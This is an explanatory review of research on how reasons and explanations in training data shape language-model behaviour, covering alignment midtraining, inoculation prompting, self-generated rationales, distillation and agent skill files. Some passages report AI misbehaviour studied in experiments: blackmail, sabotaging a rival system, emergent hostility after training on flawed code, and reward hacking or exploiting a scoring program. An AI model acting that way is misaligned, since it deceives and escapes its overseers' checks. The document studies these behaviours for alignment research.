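The comparison between 15% and 3% is between weaker and stronger ethical reasoning, not between actions with and without reasons, because the first set of responses also gave reasons. In one published example from that set, Claude considers sabotaging a rival system that it thinks is unsafe, and refuses because this would compromise its integrity. The more effective responses discussed Claude's obligations at greater length and often looked for a legitimate way to object. They may also have recommended better actions.

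The rewriting step has the same problem. When Claude revised an answer to fit the constitution, it could improve the advice, the tone and the organisation as well as the reasons. The drop from 19% to 1% shows that the quality of the answers was crucial, but not which improvement was responsible. To find out, a researcher could replace the sentences that give reasons in the finished answers with equally well-written text that gives none. If a model trained on the edited answers did much worse, the reasons would account for the difference.

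People at Anthropic wrote the constitution, but Claude applied it to thousands of situations and wrote the responses. The experiments therefore show that a model can turn a general human document into useful training material. They didn't test how well a model would learn from explanations that people wrote for each example.

The three temptations are also a narrow test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios like these, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A low rate of misbehaviour on these tests can therefore mean that a model has learned little beyond how to handle them. This seems less of a problem for the advice data, because the model trained on it also did best on a broader automated assessment of many kinds of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues accept that their tests may miss some situations.

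### What other developers found

Anthropic employees worked on both of these projects, so results from other developers are especially useful. Google DeepMind researchers adapted the methods for Gemini 3 Flash, using a document that described good traits. Fine-tuning on conversations improved the model on all four safety tests, and midtraining on documents improved it on most. The researchers spent weeks getting midtraining to work. Their early models could list the traits when asked but did not reliably show them in conversation. The version of the document that worked best explained how to balance the traits and when not to apply them, but the researchers did not test whether these explanations were the reason.

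One of their failures shows how a model can learn the wrong rule from good examples. To teach the model when to ask for clarification, they trained it on unclear questions where asking was the right response. It learned to ask every time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Both "ask when the question is unclear" and "always ask" fitted every example, and the model learned the simpler rule.

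OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result. The researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that made good choices, another on documents about AIs that made bad choices, and a third on neither. Both sets of documents included the AIs' reasons. On multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, the model trained on good choices did best and the one trained on bad choices did worst, as expected. In more realistic conversations and agent tasks, these differences mostly disappeared, and the model trained on bad choices sometimes behaved better than the one trained on good choices.

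This result contradicts the findings about cheese and email agents less directly than it seems to. OpenAI followed the documents with training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, and deliberately left out safety training, so the model had no examples of good behaviour for the documents to help it interpret. But the result does conflict with Anthropic's finding that stories improved behaviour even when the later fine-tuning was generic.

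The evidence is also mixed on whether the effects last. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of their documents survived reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found that the advantage from documents about values had disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning. The effect may last longer when later training supports the same values than when it is unrelated to them.

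### When a few examples disagree

According to the formula, a few clear examples should be able to outweigh a reason. Baines and colleagues tested this in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can follow a charter, which favours qualified crews that have had less work, or it can choose the cheapest crew. Some models read documents about clerks who follow the charter, and others read about clerks who maximise profit. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

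In the test, the two motives led to different choices. The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed the charter 90% of the time after reading about the charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after reading about profit. This is a much clearer success than the cheese experiment. But although the documents totaled 190 million tokens, replacing just 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases that contradicted them cut the first rate to 13% and the second to 46%.

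Only those 164 examples could distinguish the two motives, and all of them favoured the same one, so a learner that followed Bayes' rule would also have switched to that motive. This result alone doesn't show that the models had learned the reasons badly.

Baines and colleagues got a more worrying result when they repeated the email-agent experiment with Qwen2.5 and replaced 2% of the good conversations with bad ones. The rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31%. Without the documents, it was 65%, so the reasons still gave some protection. But real training data always contains some mistakes, and a developer can't count on documents to cancel them out.

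The researchers also tested whether documents could teach rules that no fine-tuning example had shown. The documents covered all seven charter clauses that could decide a choice, but the fine-tuning examples covered only five. The documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, and a smaller model's from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked cases of those two clauses with general descriptions. Much as in the research on students, an abstract statement seems to work better alongside an example.

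The effect also depended on the training method. In another model, reading about the charter made a difference of 34 points after ordinary fine-tuning, but only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model did write out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The GLM model that had switched to profit also still gave answers supporting the charter when asked about it. A model can therefore reproduce a reason, and even argue for it, without acting on it.

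### An instruction that limits what a model learns

Documents give a model reasons before it sees the examples. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put the explanation in the examples to stop a model from learning something. In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters, and it learned to do both. They then put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left the answers unchanged. When they tested the model without the instruction, it replied in English, often in capitals. When they trained it with an instruction about capitals instead, it replied in Spanish in ordinary letters.

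The training penalty described earlier, −log p, helps explain this. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model gives a Spanish opening a probability of 0.001 when nothing in the prompt calls for Spanish. The penalty is 6.9, and training changes the weights to make Spanish more likely in general. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.9, the penalty is only 0.1, so training does little to change the model's usual language. The capitals still have a low probability, so the model learns to use them.

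Kutasov and colleagues report the reverse effect. Training on examples of good behaviour reduced misbehaviour more when they put an instruction to be ruthless before the examples. The instruction presumably made the good responses less expected, so the model had more to learn from them.

Tan and colleagues also applied their method to emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. For example, a model that learns to write code with hidden security flaws may also start to express hostility towards humans. The examples fit both a narrow lesson about code and a broader one about being malicious. When the training examples began with "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the model still learned to write the flawed code but showed much less general hostility. The same sentence also reduced general bad behaviour with two other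 sets of training data. Earlier researchers had found that training on flawed code caused less general bad behaviour when the conversations gave an educational reason for writing it, and Tan and colleagues think this worked in the same way.

The meaning of the instruction was essential. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a very similar one that did not mention them failed. The instruction can also draw on what the model learned earlier. After the researchers taught a model that a character named Bob speaks Spanish, "You are Bob" worked about as well as an instruction that mentioned Spanish. A matching instruction about Alice, who wrote in capitals, had a weaker effect.

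An inoculated model can still occasionally show the unwanted behaviour without any special prompt, and some prompts bring it back easily. The model seems to have learned to behave that way in certain contexts.

### Can documents replace the instruction?

An instruction has to be present during training, so it doesn't help when someone else trains the model later. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether documents could protect a model in advance. They gave Llama 3.3 70B about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. They then used reinforcement learning on programming problems whose faulty tests the model could pass only by cheating.

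The documents made the model describe reward hacking more favourably, even when the researchers argued against it. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned in general than cheating models without the documents. Its training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models. An instruction during training that called cheating acceptable worked much better, and models given that instruction behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat.

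Documents could, however, teach the model a new connection. In another experiment, the documents said that AIs that cheat favour consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. After learning to cheat, the model gave more consequentialist answers to moral questions, which did not happen without the documents. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can add a new connection but have trouble overriding one established in pretraining, such as the link between cheating and bad character. This fits the formula, since a weak prior is easier to change than a strong one. Jose and Stastny also suspect that the documents meant to break that link strengthened it instead, which would explain why the model became more misaligned.

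They tested only one model and one set of problems, and a larger or more specific collection of documents might have worked. The instruction worked in their experiment but may not work on every model, since Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from it in the models they tested. Still, the experiment is a practical warning to developers, because the model passed every test of whether it had accepted the reason, and only further training showed that the reason had not changed what it would learn.

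## Who should write the explanations a model learns from?

Language models wrote the explanations in most of the recent training experiments, including those that produced C1 and QUEEN. Human experts seem the more obvious choice. A few years ago, developers who wanted thousands of good explanations had to pay people to write them.

### Paying people for their thoughts

In 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, tried to buy a large number of explanations. Its Visible Thoughts Project offered to pay for text adventures annotated with their authors' thoughts (MIRI, 2021). In these games, a player types what their character does, and a "dungeon master" describes what happens next.

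In MIRI's sample, the hero hears a shout on the way to breakfast at a school for magic. The author writes in the notes that a student called Morven has found a zombie and will attack it with fire. The author also notes that the hero's roommate knows who shouted but not about the zombie, and will worry about a fire. The player sees only the roommate's remark that he hopes Morven won't burn the place down.

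MIRI wanted the thoughts that produced each passage of a story, and ruled out explanations added afterwards. A model trained on such notes would write its thoughts before the story. People could then read the thoughts, change them, and see whether the story changed to match.

MIRI estimated that one 1,000-step adventure would run to 300,000 words, mostly thoughts, and take a skilled author two months. It guessed that training would need about 100 of them, or 20 years of one author's work. It offered $20,000 for each of the first ten, about 7 cents a word, and another $1 million to anyone who could produce 100.

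By January 2022 one team had written 266 steps that met the standard. In March 2023 MIRI stopped offering the $20,000 prizes and halved the rate for new work to $10 a step. It closed the project in May 2024. In its newsletter that month, MIRI explained that it had hoped to get a dataset and to find someone who could build an organisation around it, but had done neither. Meanwhile the field had moved on, and a dataset that would have been useful in 2022 might no longer be. The failure shows that such writing is slow and expensive, but it doesn't show whether a model would have learned from it.

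Companies still pay experts, but often for something other than explaining how they think. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models. For HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical conversations, OpenAI had 262 physicians write criteria for grading the answers. Wired reported in January 2026 that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload real work from past and current jobs. A financial model or an old work file is a demonstration, and grading criteria are a way to check answers. Neither requires experts to reconstruct their thinking, a task the surgeons in the teaching studies did incompletely.

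### STaR: learning from one's own explanations

While MIRI was looking for authors, another group found a much cheaper one. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a model write its own training explanations, starting from only ten examples. The model was GPT-J, which has six billion parameters. Its main task was CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions such as where you would put grapes just before checking out of a shop. (The answer is a grocery cart.)

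The method repeats four steps:

1. Put the ten examples in the prompt, and have the model write a rationale (its reasoning) and an answer for each of 9,741 training questions.
2. Keep the rationales that end in the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, show it the right answer as a hint and have it write a new rationale. Keep the rationale if it reaches that answer, but remove the hint.
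4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on everything kept, then go back to the first step with the new model.

The third step is an early version of the method behind C1's training material.

| Model | Accuracy on CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|
| GPT-J with ten rationales in its prompt | 36.6% |
| GPT-J fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% |
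| GPT-3, thirty times larger, fine-tuned on answers alone | 73.0% |

Some of the gain from training on explanations rather than answers alone may come from the extra calculation a model can do when it writes before answering. On grade-school mathematics, the model trained on explanations scored 10.7%, which is still weak but better than the 5.8% from training on answers alone.

Zelikman and colleagues also asked 20 people to rank rationales for questions the model had answered correctly. The raters were 74% more likely to prefer STaR's rationales to ones people had written. Zelikman and colleagues take this as evidence of how hard it is to get good explanations from people, not as evidence that the model reasoned as well as a person. Crowdworkers wrote the human rationales, so we can't tell from this comparison how an expert would have done.

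The filter in the second step checks only the answer, so it keeps bad reasoning that reaches the right one. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 30% of questions and guesses on the rest. With five choices, it guesses correctly on another 14% of all questions, so about a third of the rationales it keeps are bad. With two choices, it guesses correctly on another 35%, and more than half are bad. Lucky guesses are very rare when the answer is a long number. Zelikman and colleagues ran into this problem when they made the model's attempts more varied to collect more rationales. More of the attempts reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, and the models trained on them were worse.

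The loop also needs a model with some initial ability. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not start the loop even on arithmetic. GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right at first, but with hints it reached 32% after one round. *EpiCaR* (2026) also reports that this kind of training often makes a model's confidence a poorer guide to whether it is right.

### DeepSeek's case against human reasoning

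DeepSeek went further and started without any example rationales. It trained a model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program could check. The model made 16 attempts at each question. It earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, regardless of how it reasoned.

Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. The model's solutions grew longer during training, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Even at the starting score, training had plenty of successful attempts to reinforce. If the model had a 15.6% chance of solving each problem, at least one of 16 attempts would succeed 93% of the time.

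*DeepSeek-R1* gives several reasons for leaving out human-written reasoning, besides its tendency to omit checking: it is expensive to collect, it carries human biases, and a model that imitates it can't do better than its examples. R1-Zero is strong evidence that a model can do without such examples, but much weaker evidence that they would have held it back. To show that, DeepSeek would need to train a second copy of the model on human solutions first, then give it the same practice and compare the two.

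The stages in which DeepSeek built R1, its model for the public, come closest to such a comparison. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek had human annotators rewrite some of its correct solutions in a natural, conversational style. DeepSeek then used those rewrites as examples for a program that rewrote more, had people check the results, and fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand of them.

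| Stage | AIME 2024 | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 46.6% |
| Base model fine-tuned on rewritten solutions | 59.0% | 71.7% |
| The same after reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| Finished R1 | 79.8% | 83.3% |

The model in the second row reached 59.0%, below R1-Zero's 77.9%, but it had not yet practised against a score. It had started from the same base as R1-Zero, at around 15.6%, so a few thousand examples had produced most of the gain. DeepSeek attributes the shortfall to the small size of the set. The finished model scored slightly higher than R1-Zero, so the human editing did no lasting harm to its performance in mathematics.

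People also contributed in other ways. DeepSeek pretrained the base model on a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning. Later, it fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 were the model's own reasoning, mostly filtered for correct answers, much as in STaR. The other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing and translation, and came partly from data DeepSeek had used for an earlier model. Human annotators checked the reasoning that a model had added to some of these. For tasks without a reliable score, DeepSeek relied on human annotation and a little reinforcement learning. It stopped the reinforcement learning after a few hundred steps because with more steps the model began to exploit the program that scored it.

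Research on people gives some support to the worry that a teacher's ideas can narrow a learner's search. In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019), Maxime Derex and colleagues had people adjust four weights on a wheel to make it roll down a track faster. Each person passed designs and their speeds to the next person in a chain of five. In some chains, they also passed on a written theory of what made a wheel fast. The wheels improved along the chains, but people's understanding of them did not, and chains with theories built no better wheels than chains without them. A typical theory covered only one of the two things that mattered, and people who inherited it explored less and tended to miss the other.

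These theories came from other beginners, so the result is more a warning about incomplete explanations than about experts. The learners also had only a few tries each, whereas R1-Zero made more than five million attempts, enough to explore without a theory. A learner with few chances to practise has more to gain from a good explanation but is also less likely to discover that an explanation is bad.

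### Can the teacher be too strong?

A stronger model can write more explanations than any group of experts could, and the learner doesn't have to solve the problems itself first. But *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that small models often did better when trained on simpler text. The study fine-tuned models of different sizes on solutions to problems from a set of 7,500. One teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote long solutions in which it reflected on its own work. The other, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, wrote short ones. The table shows average scores on five mathematics tests.

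| Qwen2.5 student, parameters | Trained on long solutions | Trained on short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 |

Llama models followed the same pattern. The teacher's size also mattered. The smallest Qwen student scored 20.4 when trained on solutions from a 3-billion-parameter teacher and 16.9 when trained on solutions from a 72-billion-parameter one, while the 7-billion-parameter student did better with the large teacher. A mixture of long and short solutions worked best for the 3-billion-parameter student, which scored 45.9 when one solution in five was long.

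These comparisons leave out how well the students did before training. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) used the same data and added that score in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*. In most cases, the students had got worse, so the better choice between long and short solutions was often just the one that did less damage.

Kajitsuka and colleagues then used 15 reasoning tasks on which the students lagged far behind the teachers, such as sorting words. Each teacher's training set included every problem it solved, whereas Li and colleagues had kept only problems that both teachers solved. Training now usually helped. The smallest students still did better with the smaller teacher on eight of the eleven tasks where training helped consistently. In the comparison of solution lengths, they did better with the short-solution teacher on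 only two of ten. When one teacher was much more capable than the other, its students did as well as the other's or better. This seems to be mainly because it supplied more correct examples rather than better reasoning, which fits the finding that C1 gained more from extra puzzles than from better explanations. Most of these results come from single training runs and small tests.

Whether a strong teacher is bad for a small student depends largely on the pair. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) tested 55 pairings of eleven teachers and five students, and found that a student's results varied considerably between teachers. *Find Your Optimal Teacher* (2025) describes a program that picks a teacher for each problem to suit the student. The program gave only a small share of the problems to teachers that write long solutions.

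### Text that sounds like the learner

Fit might matter because the training penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the student gives it. Suppose that in a 100-token solution, the student already gives 90 tokens a probability of 0.9 each, and the other ten are turns of phrase that it gives a probability of 0.01 each. The 90 tokens add about 9 to the penalty and the ten add 46. More than four-fifths of the penalty therefore comes from the teacher's phrasing, and training will push hardest on that. Li and colleagues found something similar in their students, where the tokens whose probability ranking changed most were words such as "wait", "But" and "Let".

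A model's own text avoids this problem. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B scored about 2% lower on a contest test after training on programming solutions written by a stronger model from the same family than after training on its own solutions. The difference is small, but the stronger model's solutions gave no advantage.

Text that a model would have written anyway has the opposite weakness, because it contains little to learn. In STaR, the new information comes from the answer key, which is used to select rationales, and from hints, which lead the model to some rationales it would not have found. A good explanation from another author has to add something new in words the student partly expects, and the best balance probably differs between students. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) describes recent work on teachers blended from two models,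 whose students typically do best with an intermediate blend. It also notes that this research has adjusted what students learn from but has not established what their weights retain.

These results don't closely match expertise reversal. Human beginners gain most from full guidance and outgrow it, whereas the smallest models did worst with the longest solutions and the largest models gained most from them. A long solution also differs from a fuller explanation because much of its length is reconsidering and checking, which a beginner may find harder to follow than a short list of steps. A closer parallel is the algebra study in which students who didn't yet know one method did worse when they had to compare two.

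Prior knowledge seems to matter for both. Li and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model with extra mathematics training had much less trouble with long solutions than an ordinary model of the same size. The results of Kajitsuka and colleagues are closer to expertise reversal. Explanations lowered scores in mathematics, which the students had already studied heavily, and raised them on tasks where the students were far behind. But the cause may be different, since fine-tuning can overwrite what a model knows. A proper test would compare detailed and brief explanations on one model at several points in its training.

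### Know-how in a file

An author can also write explanations for a model to read during a task, which avoids any risk of overwriting the model's weights. Developers now give AI agents "skills", folders of instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts or examples, that an agent can open while it works. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on 87 tasks in fields from hydrology to finance. People had written or selected the skills, and the researchers rejected any that gave away a task's solution. Across 18 combinations of model and software, the skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

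Three of the agents also tried writing their own skills before they started.

| Agent | No skills | Human-curated skills | Own skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% | 34.9% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% | 35.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.5% |

The agents did worse with their own instructions than with none. Some never opened the files they had written, some spent so much effort on writing that they had too little left for the task, and some followed instructions that were confidently worded but wrong. Only the last problem concerns the quality of the writing. *SoK* (2026) describes an earlier version of the test that found a loss of only 1.3 percentage points, so the size of the harm also depends on the set-up.

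*SkillGenBench* (2026) raises a further objection. The agents wrote their skills after seeing the task and used them at once, so they had no earlier experience to record, whereas human contributors had often met the problem before. An agent that could test and revise its instructions might do better. *Skill∞* (2026) reports that an automatic method of improving skills, starting from a generic draft, reached 60.7% on SkillsBench tasks, compared with 56.4% for human-curated skills, 45.5% for no skills and 42.9% for skills the agent wrote without that method. A model can apparently write good instructions if it can find out which drafts work.

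The human advantage may be smaller in ordinary use than the 17 points in SkillsBench. The organisers rejected tasks where skills made no measurable difference, which inflates the average. They also did not compare skills with irrelevant text of the same length. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), performance fell substantially when agents had to decide which skills to open, and again when distracting skills were mixed in with the useful ones.

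Skills of standard length raised success by 21.5 points, while the most comprehensive raised it by only 0.7. The gains were largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smallest in mathematics, at 9.7. Li, Liu and colleagues think models have seen less of the specialised procedures that scientists use, so the instructions supply knowledge the models lack. On 13 tasks the skills made performance worse, for example by prescribing an elaborate method where the agent's usual one would have worked.

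Programmers have a similar habit of leaving a file, often called AGENTS.md, that tells coding agents about a project. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from projects whose developers had written such files. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 points, and files written by the agents' own models lowered it by about 2 points. Either change could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of file was statistically significant. Both kinds raised costs by roughly a fifth.

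The agents did follow the files. They used one installation tool 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, but this rarely turned a failure into a success. Most of the model-written files included an overview of the project, which did not help agents find the right code any sooner, since they can read the project for themselves. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that people write down only what an agent could not find in the project, such as an unusual convention. Having a stronger model write the files didn't reliably help either. It raised success by 2% on one set of tasks and lowered it by 3% on the other.

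In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran a second test with two agents, comparing a file that is always in the prompt with pages the agent looks up when needed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide for developers, lists both studies among those that found no benefit or had conflicting results.

### Choosing an author

If a program can check the answers and the model being trained is sometimes right, it usually makes sense to try the model's own explanations first. They are inexpensive to produce, match the way the model writes, and improve as the model does. R1-Zero met both conditions in mathematics. The agents that wrote their own skills could already do more than a third of the tasks, but nothing checked their instructions before they relied on them.

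A learner that never succeeds produces no good attempts to keep. A hint may be enough to fix this, as it was for GPT-J's sums. Otherwise, a person or model that can do the task has to write the first explanations, and the learner can move on to practice later, as C1 did. Using a stronger model is cheaper, if one exists. If no model can do the task, people have to write the explanations, and they should concentrate on the steps that the learner can't supply.

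Writing explanations is hardest to hand over to the model when a task has no checkable answer. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's reinforcement learning because it could not easily tell whether they were correct, and it kept human annotators for work such as writing. A model that trains on its own unchecked explanations may only learn to make the same mistakes more fluently. For these tasks, experts may help more by writing criteria for judging explanations than by narrating their own reasoning. One set of criteria can be used to sort thousands of model-written explanations, while a narrated example teaches only what the expert remembered to say. But the criteria have to cover the reasoning as well as the answer, or the model will also learn from explanations that reached a good answer by luck.

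## When should a correction come, and what should it say?

Someone who writes explanations for a training set or a skill file has to guess where the learner will go wrong. A coach can wait for the mistake, but must then decide whether to step in at once or let the learner struggle, and how much of the answer to reveal.

### Students who get stuck

In *Why Do Only Some Events Cause Learning During Human Tutoring?*, VanLehn, Siler and colleagues (2003) looked for the moments in a tutoring session when students learn. Two experienced tutors helped 42 university students solve five physics problems, which took each student three or four hours. Tutor and student sat in separate rooms, talked by phone and saw the same screen. The students took the same test before and after tutoring, and the researchers designed its questions to test each principle separately.

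The researchers then checked what happened when principles that students had missed on the first test came up in the tutoring. The table covers four principles.

| What happened when the principle came up | Cases where the student learned it |
|---|---|
| The student got stuck, made an error, or was right but unsure | 33 of 62 (53%) |
| The tutor did the step | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| The student did the step correctly and showed no doubt | 2 of 19 (11%) |

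VanLehn and colleagues call the situation in the first row an impasse, and recommend that tutors let students reach one. The evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages, because the researchers observed impasses rather than creating them. Most of the cases in the last row also came from one problem whose wording gave the answer away, so students could get it right without knowing the principle.

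What the tutors said after an impasse mattered less than one might expect, and how it mattered depended on the principle. For example, all 15 students who had missed the principle of deceleration gave the wrong answer when asked which way a descending lift accelerates as it slows down (upwards). The tutors tried definitions, analogies and leading questions, but none was reliably better than the others. Students were more likely to solve a later problem about a truck if the tutor had stated the general rule that an object slowing down accelerates in the direction opposite to its motion.

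Another principle was an equation for distance travelled. Among students who wrote it incorrectly, four of the six whose tutor explained the error learned the correct version, compared with one of the seven whose tutor only corrected it. None of the eight students whose tutor gave a mathematical derivation learned the equation, while half of the other 14 did. The researchers made many such comparisons with few students, so some of these differences could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that a tutor should let the student reach an impasse, ask the student to find and explain the right step, and explain it only if the student can't.

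### Tutors who stopped explaining

In *Learning from human tutoring* (Chi, Siler and colleagues, 2001), eleven tutors each helped an eighth-grade student read a text about the heart and circulation. The tutors talked three times as much as the students, and over half of their statements were explanations. A week later, the tutors each taught a different student and were told not to explain or give feedback, but to use prompts such as "Could you explain or put this in your own words?"

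The average number of explanations per session fell from 327 to 7, and the amount of feedback halved. The sessions took the same time, but the students now said nearly twice as much. Their test scores were about the same.

| Questions | Normal tutoring | Prompts instead of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Category 1 (easiest) | 64% | 65% |
| Category 2 | 45% | 46% |
| Category 3 | 35% | 33% |
| Category 4 (applying the text to health) | 31% | 41% |

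None of the differences was statistically significant, though with 11 students per group the study could have missed a fairly large one. The study also had no group that read the text without a tutor. Chi and colleagues point to their own 1994 experiment with a very similar text, in which students who got prompts beat students who read it twice by 0.37 standard deviations.

The result doesn't mean that tutors can say anything. Nearly three-quarters of the prompts mentioned the subject matter, as in "What do you think a septum is?", which showed the student where to look. The explanations were useful too. Some gave away answers to test questions, and on those questions the students who heard them earned 75% of the points, compared with 44% for students who got prompts. The students who got prompts made up the difference on other questions. They also had the text, so they could look up what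 they didn't know. A physics student who has forgotten an equation and has no book can't get it from a prompt.

Tutors may also explain badly because they don't respond to the student. Chi closely analyzed one physics student's session and found that the tutor ignored five of the six occasions when the student showed confusion. A tutor who does this is lecturing to one person and loses the advantage of having seen the mistake.

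### Feedback that learners come to rely on

If impasses help, a tutor who corrects every slip immediately may correct too soon. Chi and colleagues describe experiments with a computer tutor for the programming language Lisp. Students who got feedback on their errors generally did better on the final test than students who got none. Compared with delayed feedback, immediate feedback halved the time students needed to reach the required standard but did not necessarily improve their test scores.

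Research on movement suggests another drawback of constant feedback. In *Reduced Frequency of Knowledge of Results Enhances Motor Skill Learning* (1990), Carolee Winstein and Richard Schmidt had people practise moving a lever in a set pattern. Some saw their error after every attempt, while others saw it after half of their attempts on average, often at first and less often later. The groups did about equally well during practice, but the group that had received less feedback did better on a later test without feedback. A common explanation is that people who get constant feedback rely on it to fix the next attempt and don't learn to judge their own movements. This may apply less to complex skills, where a beginner can't tell what went wrong without help. Gabriele Wulf and Charles Shea warned in 2002 that principles drawn from simple laboratory movements often don't carry over to complex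 skills.

A teacher therefore can't judge feedback by how well people perform while getting it. The same is true of a language model with a comment in its prompt, because the comment doesn't change the model's weights.

### How a comment becomes a training signal

VanLehn later suggested that human tutoring is the most likely analogue to a person teaching a machine. But a training program can't use a comment directly, so early methods relied on revised answers. In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had a model rewrite its answers in response to people's comments, then fine-tuned it on the best rewrites. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) develops this idea by training a model to make its first answers more like those it gives after a comment.

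Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, found a way to use the comment without a rewrite. Their method, SDPO, uses one model in two roles:

1. The model answers a question. In this role it is the student.
2. A program or a person responds to the answer. If the answer is computer code, the response might be an error message that gives the faulty line and the input that caused the failure.
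3. The same model, now in the role of teacher, gets the question and the response in its prompt. It doesn't write anything. The training program runs it over the student's original answer and records the probability it gives to each possible next token at each position.
4. The training program adjusts the weights so that the student's probabilities, without the response in the prompt, move closer to the teacher's.

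The third step is quick because a model can process existing text much faster than it can write new text. If another attempt at the same question succeeded, the teacher sees that solution too.

In one of their examples, Qwen3-8B has to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It writes `list(range(1, n + 1))`. In Python, a range stops just before its second number, so this list ends with n. The response is "Don't include n." The fix is to delete "+ 1". At each position, the method compares the two roles using

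log(probability with the comment / probability without it).

Suppose the model has reached `range(1, n` and has to choose the next token. The probabilities here are invented.

| Next token | Without the comment | With the comment | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | 0.95 | 0.10 | −2.25 |
| ) | 0.04 | 0.85 | 3.06 |

Training makes the plus sign less likely and the closing bracket more likely. The comment makes no difference at the start of the function, where both roles might give "def" a probability of 0.99. The log of the ratio is then zero, so training doesn't change that token's probability. The comment never mentioned the plus sign, so the model had to identify the wrong token from what it had already learned about Python.

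Training on a score can't single out the plus sign in this way. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, and one passes and scores 1 while the rest score 0. The average score is 0.125, so each failed attempt gets 0 − 0.125 = −0.125, and the training program applies that number to every token in that attempt, including "def".

### How much did the comments add?

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 programming-contest problems. The model practised on these problems with half of the tests visible, and its final score was based on the full set. The results therefore measure how well it learned to solve problems it had practised, not its performance on new ones.

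| Training of Qwen3-8B | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 27.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on a score | 41.2% |
| Fine-tuning on successful answers the model wrote with feedback in its prompt | 42.7% |
| SDPO | 48.8% |

SDPO also matched the final result of training on a score with a quarter as many attempts. Some of this advantage came from the words and some from the other things the teacher saw, and the researchers separated the two effects in shorter runs.

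| What the teacher saw besides the question | Problems the student solved |
|---|---|
| Error messages and test results | 39.9% |
| A correct solution from another attempt | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, and the student's failed attempt | 44.5% |

Error messages alone did no better than training on a score, which reached 41.2%, although the model trained on a score had trained for longer. When combined with a correct solution, error messages added almost 6 percentage points. Showing the teacher the failed attempt did harm because it made the teacher more likely to repeat the same approach.

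A solution can replace the comments. On science questions and tasks using software tools, the model got only a score, and the teacher was given a successful attempt if there was one. SDPO averaged 70.2% on new questions of the same kinds, compared with 66.6% for ordinary training on a score, though it did worse in biology. So some of the benefit comes from comparing a failure with a success, much as students learned algebra from comparing two solutions.

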